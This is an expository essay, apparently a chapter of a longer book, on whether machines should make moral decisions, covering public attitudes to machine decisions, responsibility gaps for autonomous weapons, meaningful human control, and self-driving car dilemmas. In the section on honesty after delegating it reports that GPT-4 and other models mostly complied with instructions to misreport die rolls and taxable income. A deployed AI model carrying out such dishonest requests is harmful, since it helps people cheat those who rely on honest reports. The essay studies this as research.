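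The experiments also don't show that people object specifically to machines making moral decisions. Bigman and Gray acknowledged that they had not included everyday decisions for comparison, so some of the aversion may apply to machines making any decision. Their participants were also judging other people's emergencies. A parent whose own child needed the operation might care less about who decides and more about the chance of success.

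### What changes people's minds

People seem more reluctant to hand a decision to a machine when the stakes are higher, although the evidence is indirect. Europeans were more comfortable with a robot colleague than with a robot surgeon, but those robots differ in more than the stakes. Bigman and Gray used only cases where life or liberty was at risk. To isolate the effect of the stakes, a study would have to vary the possible harm while keeping the machine and the task the same.

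Bigman and Gray argued that people were reluctant because machines seem to lack a mind. They distinguished *agency*, the ability to think and plan, from *experience*, the ability to feel. Participants rated the parole computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience. In the experiments on fatal surgery and the failed missile strike, the statistical gap between human and machine disappeared once the researchers accounted for ratings of agency and experience.

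In some scenarios, the researchers had told participants that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Those words could have caused the aversion, so they repeated the missile experiment without them, and the aversion remained (the table shows this repeat). In another experiment, they varied the description of a human colonel's mind. Participants found a colonel with little capacity for feeling less acceptable than one with plenty, at 2.76 against 3.24, and a lower capacity for thought had a similar effect.

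Bigman and Gray's most direct test on a machine did not work as they had hoped. Participants heard a medical computer say either in a flat voice that it had no emotions or in an expressive voice that it could feel. The expressive version raised its score for experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but its acceptability rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspected that people found a machine claiming to have feelings eerie. The experience score was also still very low, at 1.95 out of 5, so most listeners probably did not believe the computer.

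Lack of accountability may also explain why people rate a computer low on both mind and acceptability, since nobody can question it or punish it afterwards. The N-Reasons respondents who opposed autonomous Predators talked more about responsibility than about feeling. Bigman and Gray did not measure accountability separately, so their results cannot rule out this explanation.

Expertise strongly affected people's preferences in one experiment but had no significant effect in another. In the first, participants chose between a doctor and a computer. When both were right 75% of the time, only 7% chose the computer. When the computer was right 95% of the time and the doctor still 75%, 72% did. In the other experiment, each participant read about only one decision maker and rated it. A 95% success rate gave the computer no significant advantage, even though all participants had read that doctors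 average 75%.

Psychologists call the reluctance to rely on machine judgement *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term in 2015 for people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. The 7% result shows a broader form of it, since nobody had seen the computer fail. The 72% result looks like the opposite tendency, a preference for machine judgement called *algorithm appreciation*. Bigman and Gray found both tendencies with the same surgical dilemma, depending on whether people saw the two success rates side by side. Real patients rarely see such a comparison, and even among the participants who did, more than a quarter chose a doctor who would fail five times as often as the machine.

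It also matters whether the machine decides or only advises. Given three options for the surgery, 4 people out of 100 wanted the computer to decide, 32 wanted the doctor alone to decide, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation. This last option fits the most common reason N-Reasons respondents gave for arming remotely operated Predators, which was that a human still makes the key decisions. But the option doesn't specify how often the doctor would disagree with the computer. If the doctor nearly always follows the recommendation, the computer is in effect making the decision.

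None of the three options let the computer decide while the doctor watched and could overrule it, as a safety driver can in a self-driving car. The power to overrule may matter, since the lay group's most popular reason for accepting the bathing robot in the N-Reasons answers included the condition that the patient could control it. But control by the patient differs from control by a supervisor, and neither Moon nor Bigman and Gray varied the two separately.

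### Expectations and blame

People who would rather not have a machine decide still have views on what it should do if it must. Wasielewska's *Expectations towards the Morality of Robots* reviewed three studies that used imagined scenarios. Participants expected the utilitarian choice, the one that does the most good overall, more strongly from robots than from humans. An example is saving the larger number of people. Participants were also less willing to accept a robot taking away someone's autonomy than a human doing so, which is relevant to care.

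In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked participants about blame in a scenario where a runaway train would kill several people unless a human or robot diverted it towards one person. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for failing to divert the train. They blamed the human more for diverting it than for doing nothing, even though they generally thought diverting it was permissible.

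People might therefore blame a robot designed to copy behaviour they forgive in a human. But the N-Reasons respondents were less sure about what a driverless train should do. The largest group, 44%, stayed neutral, and their most popular reason was that the train should have sensors to make it stop. Many people evidently regard such a dilemma as a design failure, but they can't say so in an experiment that forces a choice between two outcomes.

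### Stated reluctance and actual choices

People who rate an imaginary computer face no consequences, so their ratings may not predict what they would do. But the reluctance also appears in some real choices. As Bigman and Gray noted, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that people playing economic games preferred to delegate decisions to other people rather than to machines.

Many people will delegate a dull task to a machine when little is at stake. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 801 Americans to report ten die rolls. Those who could let a machine report for them did so about half the time. In the team's later experiments, participants did the task themselves and also delegated it to humans and to machines. Afterwards, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future.

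The two figures come from different people at different points, so they do not show anyone acting against a stated preference. They do suggest that a general opinion about machines does not reliably predict whether a particular person will hand over a decision. People also "delegate" to many machines without choosing to, because a hospital or an employer has already made the choice for them. Nobody in these experiments faced that situation in a real clinic or car.

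### Honesty after delegating

Köbis and colleagues were mainly interested in what delegation does to the person who delegates. Each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent per point reported. An honest report came to 35 cents, and someone who claimed ten sixes got 60. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways:

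- by rules, stating which number the machine should report for each roll;
- by examples, choosing whether to train it on honest, sometimes inflated or always inflated reports;
- by a goal, setting a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. The researchers' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. The rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" is plainly an instruction to lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

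Part of the drop in honesty with the dial might come from the scoring. Only the far end of the scale counted as honest, so anyone who picked a middle setting as a harmless compromise counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories. Between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the most dishonest setting, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

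A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were almost the same. Dishonest people might have been more likely to delegate when given the choice, but that cannot explain the result of the first experiment, where people had no choice.

In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, for a human and for a chatbot. The writers said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for chatbots. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people asked chatbots to declare 82.9% of it and humans 85.0%, a real but small difference. So instructing a machine rather than a human did little to increase the cheating people asked for. The dial and the training examples had larger effects, because they let people get a dishonest result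 without describing it.

Humans and chatbots differed far more in how they responded. When an instruction asked for full cheating on the die rolls, OpenAI's GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, although the humans would earn a bonus for complying. On the tax task the figures were 61% and 26%. Three other models also mostly complied. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. However, the ban has to mention the particular task, and someone has to think of it in advance. All four models are old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current systems. The findings about how people use rules, examples and dials do not depend on those models, because the machines in those experiments ran simple programs.

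Delegation can loosen people's scruples even without a machine. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who chose a human agent to share out money tended to pick agents who would give the least away. But delegation can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), which also recounts the Hamman experiment, concerns a game in which members of a group must each contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. As the title indicates, people cooperated more when artificial agents acted for them.

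Köbis and colleagues recommended against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Their experiments involved cents and die rolls, and how far the results extend to robots is uncertain. But care home managers might give a robot the goal of "efficient" bathing even if they would never write a rule telling it to hurry a frightened resident.

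## What is lost when a decision is handed to a machine?

Participants in Bigman and Gray's experiments preferred a human decision maker even after reading that the machine's decision had turned out well. They may have been prejudiced against machines, or they may have noticed a real loss. Philosophers have tried to work out what that loss could be. Most wrote about weapons, but many of their arguments apply to cars and care robots too.

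### The case for delegating

Anyone who objects to delegation has to answer a simple argument:

1. In some task, a machine would wrongly harm fewer people than a human would.
2. No other arrangement that we could realistically adopt would do better still.
3. Nothing else at stake outweighs the deaths and injuries avoided.
4. So we should let the machine do the task.

For self-driving cars, this question is mostly arithmetic. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and self-driving cars would kill 800. Some of those 800 would be people a human driver would have avoided, and their families would have a real grievance, but each year of delay would mean 200 more deaths.

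Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued similarly about weapons. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, did not expect robots to behave perfectly in war, only better than soldiers do. He gave six reasons:

- A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It will eventually have better sensors than a human.
- It feels no fear or anger.
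- It need not force new information to fit what it already expects. Arkin thought this human failing helped to explain why the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- Working alongside soldiers, it could report their crimes.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers came mainly from a 2006 US Surgeon General's report on American troops in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging their property needlessly. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. These figures are disturbing, but none of them measures unlawful killings, so the survey does not show how many a better weapon might prevent.

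The second premise is a bigger problem for Arkin. A remotely operated weapon also has no life to protect and can carry the same sensors, and an unarmed robot could report war crimes. The fair comparison is between an autonomous weapon and a human with the best available equipment. Arkin's case then depends largely on the machine's speed and lack of emotion.

Emotion can also save lives. Arkin himself cited an American study from the Second World War in which only 15% of 400 men had fired at the enemy during an engagement. Historians dispute that figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, a robot without that reluctance will kill some people those soldiers would have spared.

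The number of attacks matters as well. A weapon that halves civilian deaths per attack does not reduce total civilian deaths if it leads a government to order twice as many attacks.

Arkin admitted that it was too early to say whether his project would succeed. The unsolved problems he listed included telling combatants from non-combatants and making clear who is responsible for a robot's mission. He still thought the goal worth pursuing. If a machine did meet it, anyone who still objected would have to argue that something other than the number of victims matters.

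### The responsibility gap

One thing that may be lost is responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that we may hold people responsible only for what they can control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can tell from the operating instructions who had control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

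A machine that continues to learn after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a robot pet, an advanced version of Sony's toy dog AIBO, that learns to save its battery by galloping. It gallops around the flat and injures a small child. The parents could not have predicted this, and Matthias thought the manufacturer could not have either. Engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned the way they can read lines of code, and making errors is part of how a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias thought modern societies could not do without such machines, so he wanted a moral and legal way of dealing with the gap in responsibility.

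Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that it is wrong to use an autonomous weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He thought we owe this even to our enemies, because killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

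In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It knows that they are surrendering and perhaps calculates that guarding them would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow argued that each of the candidates for blame has a defence:

- *The programmers* may have warned the buyer about the risk. In any case, a system that learns and chooses for itself can do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
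- *The commander* took a risk by sending the aircraft, much as an officer does who fires artillery that may land off target. But a shell does not choose its target. The more the aircraft really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.
- *The machine* cannot be punished, because punishment requires suffering of a kind that could move us to sympathy or remorse.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can make enough of his own decisions that his commander does not fully control him, but he does not understand enough to be blamed for what he does.

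This argument works only if the aircraft is independent enough to excuse the commander but not so much like a person that it can be held responsible itself. Sparrow accepted that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. He worried that faster combat and jammed radio links would push armies to remove the human. But a weapon that operates without human supervision does not necessarily set its own goals. In another essay, Arkin said he did not mean "autonomy" in the philosopher's sense, which involves free will. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects the gap argument as resting on an incoherent assumption.

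Matthias's version requires only a machine that behaves in ways its makers and users could not foresee, and such machines are common. This makes it harder to dismiss than Sparrow's, although its conclusion is milder.

### Can anyone fill the gap?

Existing duties fill much of the gap in responsibility. A man who lets a dog he knows to be unpredictable run loose in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying that he did not know which child it would bite. A firm that releases a learning machine knows that it may do something unexpected, and can be blamed for testing, limiting or monitoring it carelessly. Schulzke argued in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible, because it already distributes responsibility among people at different levels.

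This works well when someone has been careless, but the blame may be smaller than the harm. An officer who skipped a test before using Sparrow's aircraft is guilty of recklessness, not of ordering the murder of prisoners. If everyone took proper care, there may be nobody to blame.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, proposed closing this gap by assigning responsibility in advance. A president or general would sign a "blank check", accepting blame and punishment for whatever the robots did, in exchange for the prestige of the office. The signer would be responsible even for acts they had not caused. They compared this to a ship's captain who answers for her officers, and argued that if nobody is willing to sign, the robots should not be deployed.

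The proposal would give one powerful person a strong reason to insist on testing, but it is less clear that it would make her guilty. If a man's brother volunteers to serve his prison sentence, the court has someone to punish, but he didn't commit the crime. Champagne and Tonkens expected this objection and replied that an informed adult who consents can be responsible for something she didn't cause. That is plausible when responsibility means paying compensation or resigning from office, but harder to accept when it means moral blame. Sparrow thought the dead soldiers' relatives deserved to have someone who was morally to blame.

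The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* also tries to fill the gap from the machine's side, arguing that robots useful to an army should be able to respond to blame. A robot that changes its conduct when criticised would be safer, but Champagne and Tonkens, discussing a similar idea, noted that correcting a robot's program leaves its original act unpunished.

Some gaps may just be tolerable. Societies already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and Matthias noted that they spread the cost through taxes and insurance. In the invented country with 1,000 road deaths, it would be strange to let 200 more people die each year so that there was a driver to blame for each death. The families of crash victims need money and an explanation, and a law could require manufacturers to provide both even when no one is guilty. (How the law treats self-driving cars comes later.)

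War differs from driving because a government may want a gap in responsibility. An army may gain from the deaths of surrendering soldiers if it can call the killing a machine's unforeseeable choice, whereas a car company gains nothing from hitting a pedestrian. Sparrow also allowed for accidents, but he objected to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thought anti-personnel mines were wrong partly for this reason.

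### Does a machine need the right reasons?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offered two objections to autonomous weapons. One would apply even if a weapon never made a mistake and a named officer accepted responsibility for everything it did.

The other objection is that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules. Applying any rule takes judgement, so a machine that only follows rules will eventually go wrong. This is a serious problem for a robot like Arkin's, which depends on translating the laws of war into a form a computer can use. But the objection is a prediction about performance, so a machine that performed perfectly would refute it. It is also weaker against systems that learn from examples instead of following written rules, though they make mistakes of their own.

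The objection that survives perfect performance runs roughly as follows:

1. When someone takes a life, it matters morally whether he acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for reasons, because it does not hold anything to be a reason.
3. So there is something wrong with letting a machine decide to kill, even if it kills only the people whom a good soldier would have killed.

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues described a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only lawful targets. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him. They also considered a sociopathic soldier, who is more like a machine because moral reasons don't move him.

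The obvious reply is that a weapon has no reasons at all, unlike the racist, whose reasons are bad. A thermostat has no reasons for keeping a family warm either, and nobody objects to that. On this view, the reasons that matter belong to the people who use the machine, and an officer may have excellent reasons for sending an autonomous weapon against an invading tank column.

Purves and colleagues would answer that the weapon, not the officer, chooses the individual victims. This also separates it from a thermostat or a traditional landmine. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, so it makes no choice that could be made for the wrong reasons. But a mine that used sensors to let children pass and exploded only under soldiers would be choosing whom to kill. Purves and colleagues accepted the awkward consequence that their objection applies to this mine and not to the ordinary one.

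They claimed only that the absence of reasons always counts against an autonomous weapon, and allowed that fewer mistakes could outweigh this objection. They did not conclude that we should keep using the ordinary mine. Their position is consistent but rather weak. If sparing a few children can outweigh the objection, it gives us little reason to reject a weapon that really is better than soldiers. They also hoped that the objection would not condemn self-driving cars, whose main task is to get somewhere, not to decide who dies.

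### Dignity

A related argument concerns the person targeted. Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a human has to make the decision to kill, and that automating the decision dehumanises it. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a similar concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. On this view, even a lawful target is owed a human being who considers whether he should die, which a machine cannot do because it doesn't understand what a life is worth. Human Rights Watch made the argument again in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), objecting that autonomous weapons reduce people to data.

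This argument may condemn too much. If dignity requires considering each person individually, most of modern warfare violates it. A gunner who shells a hillside never sees the men on it, let alone considers them one by one. Defenders of the argument can accept part of this conclusion. Few people defend landmines, and Sparrow was happy to condemn them. But the argument would also require a ban on artillery, which is much harder to accept.

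Defenders of the objection can reply that the gunner at least decided to shell that hillside at that moment, knowing who was probably there. Someone who releases a weapon to search a province for a month has decided much less. This seems right, but it makes the objection about how much people delegate. An autonomous weapon that may attack only warships, in one stretch of sea, for the next ten minutes leaves more to human judgement than many minefields do.

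A conscript who might survive because a robot holds its fire has little reason to prefer a frightened human opponent. The dignity argument therefore looks weakest where the machine would kill fewer people than a human soldier would. When Sparrow reconsidered the subject in *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concluded that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but is still strong enough to support a ban.

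Away from war, the complaint is usually about machines that judge people. A thermostat regulates a room and passes no judgement on anyone in it. Bigman and Gray's parole computer does judge the prisoner, and so does a care robot that decides a resident is too confused to go outside. Even if the decision is correct, the resident may reasonably want to explain herself to someone who can understand her and change the decision. An appeal to a human would meet much of this complaint without forbidding the robot to make the first decision. It would be no use to the target of a missile. (Whether robots deceive people in care or deprive them of company is a separate worry, for a later section.)

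### Should robots be able to reason morally?

In *Moral Machines* (2009), the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued that if robots are going to make these decisions anyway, designers should make them better at ethics. Designers can settle the ethics of a simple machine in advance, but as robots work with less supervision in less predictable places, they will meet situations that no designer foresaw. They will need some ability to detect what matters morally and adjust their behaviour. Philosophers call a machine with this ability an artificial moral agent. Wallach and Allen did not think it required consciousness or full moral agency. They called this intermediate stage "functional morality", and considered both programming ethical principles into machines and letting machines learn from experience as ways to achieve it.

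Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins replied in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They found none of the usual reasons for building such machines convincing, including the claims that they are inevitable, that they would prevent harm and that the public would trust them. They mainly argued that a robot can work in a morally important setting without doing any moral reasoning. A bathing robot could scald someone, for example, but a limit on the water temperature would prevent that. Calling the limit "ethics" does not make the robot safer, and may encourage people to trust it with decisions it should not make. They wanted companies to hold off selling artificial moral agents until there were better reasons for making them.

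Van Wynsberghe and Robbins seem to be right that, for robots with narrow tasks, it is easier and safer to keep the robot away from moral problems than to teach it to solve them. Arkin's project is a mixed case. He wanted what he called "bounded morality", in which a weapon applies the laws of war without trying to work out right and wrong for itself. That aim is philosophically modest but still very difficult to engineer, because the laws themselves require judgements about who is a civilian and how much harm is proportionate.

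Their advice is harder to follow with a general-purpose robot. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good must make its own moral judgements. A household robot that takes any spoken request will eventually get one that no safety limit covers. Nobody can state every norm in advance, and the models in the NormAct tests often failed to notice which norm applied.

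This is evidence that such robots need something like moral perception, but not that engineers can supply it. In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) called it plausible that robots will lack many of the capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy. If so, a firm that cannot make its robot notice a frightened resident should sell a robot that does less.

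### Control without a hand on the controls

Another response is to leave moral reasoning to people and work out how they can remain in control of machines they are not steering. Campaigners and diplomats call this "meaningful human control", but they have not agreed on what it requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

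A human in the loop does not have meaningful control if she only presses a button whenever a light comes on. Even real influence on events isn't enough if she does not understand what the machine can do.

They based the definition on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first test, since he can see a strong reason to leave the house and still be unable to go. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turned the two tests into conditions for control:

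- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is able to understand, both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

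The "would" in the tracking condition matters because a machine can give the right answer for the wrong reason. One image classifier labelled animals as wolves or huskies by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A long record of correct answers does not establish tracking if all the tests had the same weakness.

Tracing works like our judgement of a drunk driver. He may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. In the same way, a person may be in control of a machine because of what she understood and decided months earlier, even if she isn't watching when it acts.

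### A delivery robot injures a pedestrian

In a hypothetical case, a company's delivery robots carry meals along city pavements and learn from experience which routes are quickest. One robot has learned to keep close to the shopfronts, where fewer people walk. It hits a man who is crouching in a doorway to tie his shoelace and breaks his wrist.

To apply the tracking condition, investigators first have to decide whose reasons count. The customer wants hot food and the company wants fast deliveries, but the city requires robots to give way to pedestrians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that, for cars, traffic rules set by public authorities should take priority over a driver's own interpretation of them, and the same seems right for robots on pavements.

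The investigators then repeat the scene with small changes. Suppose the robot stops for a man standing in the doorway but not for one crouching there, because it has learned to recognise people by their upright shape. It relies on a cue that usually accompanies people, as the classifier relied on snow. Its 10,000 deliveries were safe only because few people had crouched in its way.

Suppose instead that the robot recognised the man but did not slow down, because the company had set the penalty for late deliveries too high. In this case it was responding to the facts and to the company's reasons, but not to the city's. The company has to change what it rewards, because more data about crouching people would not help.

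For tracing, the investigators look for one person who understood both the robot's limits and their own responsibility for what it did. An engineer knew the robot had trouble with crouching people, but she assumed the operations manager would keep it away from busy doorways. The manager knew he would have to answer for any injuries, but he believed the robot could detect everybody. A remote supervisor was watching 20 robots and had less than a second to react. No one person had both kinds of understanding, so tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described the same pattern in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, and commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon.

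This is a more ordinary kind of responsibility gap than Sparrow's, and the company can do something about it. The engineer could brief the manager before he approves each route. Arkin suggested something similar for weapons, a "responsibility advisor" that would show a commander before a mission what she was taking responsibility for. The city could also give the robots their own lane, since the tracking condition allows people to simplify the surroundings instead of improving the machine.

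Even if the company does all this, a robot may one day hurt someone in a way nobody could have foreseen. But the two conditions are necessary for control, and they make it harder for a company to describe an ordinary failure of communication as an unforeseeable accident.

### Problems with the two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admitted that their definition leaves open whose reasons are relevant. Two people can agree on every fact about the delivery robot and still disagree about whether it was under control, because one thinks the company's reasons count and the other does not. So the definition cannot settle who should decide what a robot does, because anyone applying it has to answer that question first.

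A machine can be under human control and still act badly. They discussed a commander who knows that her weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They held that the weapon is under her control, because it does what she wants and the crime can be traced to her. On the same reasoning, a delivery robot that ignores pedestrians because its owner told it to would also be under control. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robots on public streets must respond to society's rules. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, set out to resolve an ambiguity in how such accounts are stated, and the commander's case shows how easily one arises. "The relevant reasons" might mean the reasons that the people in charge actually have or those they ought to have. The first meaning helps us assign blame, while the second helps engineers design a robot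 that behaves decently.

The conditions also don't set thresholds, such as how many kinds of pedestrian a robot must recognise before its tracking is good enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought these would depend on the setting, so a healthcare robot would have to respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. That is sensible, but somebody still has to choose the threshold for each setting.

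The tracing condition has become harder to meet since 2018. A robot that runs on a large language model may have learned its behaviour from more text than anyone could read, so its makers may know its capabilities only from tests. They could still meet the condition by learning where the robot fails and keeping it out of those situations, but they would have to want to know. A manager who turns a delivery robot's dial towards speed, like the people who cheated with a dial in the die-roll experiments, may find it convenient not to ask how the robot will save the time. If the company made the manager state how close to a person the robot may pass, and at what speed, he would have to think about the man in the doorway before the robot got there.

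## Who should decide what a self-driving car does in an unavoidable crash?

A human driver in an emergency usually reacts before thinking, so nobody decides beforehand whom she will hit. A self-driving car follows a program that engineers may have finished years before the crash, with plenty of time to think about what the car should do.

Jason Millar of ORI, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, described what he called the Tunnel Problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are alone in a self-driving car on a one-lane mountain road, approaching a narrow tunnel. A child runs out, trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can carry on and kill the child, or steer into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

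He thought there was no correct answer about what the car should do that a designer could look up, and that people arguing about it had neglected who has the authority to decide. Being able to write the program does not give designers the right to impose a moral choice on everyone who rides in the car.

Millar based his answer on medical ethics. A cancer patient decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether the staff should try to restart her heart. Doctors who override such choices for the patient's own good are being paternalistic. Millar argued that the Tunnel Problem is also an end-of-life decision for the person in the car, so a manufacturer who makes it for her practises "paternalism by design". A very old driver might always want to die rather than kill a child, and an animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to avoid a deer. Doctors seek consent only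 when a decision is serious enough, and Millar wanted designers to use a similar test, because asking about everything would delay a technology that could save many lives.

The comparison with medicine only partly fits, because a patient who refuses treatment risks her own life, while a passenger who tells the car to drive on is also deciding for the child. A closer parallel is two patients who need the same ventilator, and no hospital should let one of them decide who gets it. Millar's argument therefore strongly supports the passenger's claim to sacrifice herself, but gives much weaker support to a claim to have the child killed. His defenders could reply that morality rarely requires anyone to die for a stranger. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that each passenger should decide when she may put her own life first.

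### What ORI's readers answered

ORI put the problem to Robohub's readers and reported the answers of 93 men and 20 women on the site in *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014). Of these readers, 64% said the car should go straight and kill the child, while 36% wanted it to swerve. ORI had expected people to find the question hard, but 48% called it easy, and that share was almost the same on both sides. When asked who should decide, 44% chose the passenger, 33% lawmakers and only 12% the manufacturer or designer.

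ORI also asked for reasons, which it analysed in Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014). The most common reason for going straight (32%) was that the child was at fault for being there. Another 20% thought a car should always put its passenger first. One wrote, "I bought the car. It should protect me." A further 13% worried that people would not buy cars that might sacrifice them, which would be worse for society if self-driving cars prevent accidents. Among those who chose to swerve, 36% gave altruistic reasons and 14% said the child had more years to live. Others did not want to live with the guilt, or thought that anyone who gets into a car accepts its risks.

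Of those who wanted the passenger to decide, 55% appealed to freedom. Those who preferred lawmakers were split fairly evenly between impartiality, democratic legitimacy and the need for one standard. Those who preferred the makers mainly trusted their expertise, though 13% gave distrust of lawmakers as a reason. That 13% is about two people, since about 14 of the 113 respondents (12%) chose the makers.

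These respondents chose to take part, and people who visit a robotics website probably don't represent the general public. Even in a random sample of 113, the passenger's lead over lawmakers could easily be due to chance. The poll also asked every respondent to imagine being in the car. The percentages might have been different if it had begun "Your daughter has tripped in front of a tunnel". A sample like this can still show that people disagree, that many on both sides are confident, and what reasons they give. Some of those reasons are worth considering even if only a few people hold them.

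Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) used cases from the philosopher Patrick Lin. In one, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider would probably do less harm, but it would punish him for being careful. Only 2% of respondents chose to hit the helmeted rider, and 10% chose the other. The largest group, 45%, wanted the car just to brake, while 30% thought it should not be able to detect helmets and 3% wanted it to choose at random.

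ORI counted the braking answer as a vote for chance, which is a little misleading, since a car that only brakes will hit whoever is in front of it, while a coin toss gives both riders the same odds. Respondents' general principle also did not match their judgement of the helmet case. When ORI asked for a general rule, 52% wanted to minimise overall harm to pedestrians and passengers by spreading it out, but hardly any of them can have applied this rule to the helmet case.

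### A car for other people to buy

Researchers soon tested the worrying prediction about buyers on a larger scale. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), published in *Science* the following year, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in all. They paid participants 25 cents each, and this sample was not representative either.

In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians, but only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, as in the Tunnel Problem. Participants still leaned towards the sacrifice when they imagined a relative in the car with them and many pedestrians in the road.

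They did not want to own such a car. They rated their likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 people. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different programs. The program that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

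Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each person is tempted not to. In an invented example, a town has a million people, who all own a car and walk equally often. Ten times a year, a car has to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians.

| Your car | Everyone else's cars | Your yearly risk of dying this way (invented data) |
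|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | Minimise deaths | 10 in a million |
| Protects you | Minimise deaths | 0 |
| Minimises deaths | Protect their passengers | 110 in a million |
| Protects you | Protect their passengers | 100 in a million |

You are safer in a car that puts your safety first, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one for this reason, everyone's risk is ten times what it would be if they had all bought cars that don't.

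Governments often deal with such dilemmas by making a rule, but participants were mostly against a law that would force cars to sacrifice their passengers, even to save ten people. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a law, compared with 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the rule might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. In the invented country where self-driving cars would cut annual road deaths from 1,000 to 800, delaying the cars by one year would mean 200 more deaths. If a sacrifice rule caused that delay but saved five more lives a year, it would take 40 years to make up for it.

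This is a reason for caution, although the only evidence for it is what people said about a product they could not yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues noted that their results captured opinion when the issue was very new to the public and might not last. The surveys also asked about buying, and someone who would never buy a car that might sacrifice her may still take a driverless taxi without asking how it is programmed.

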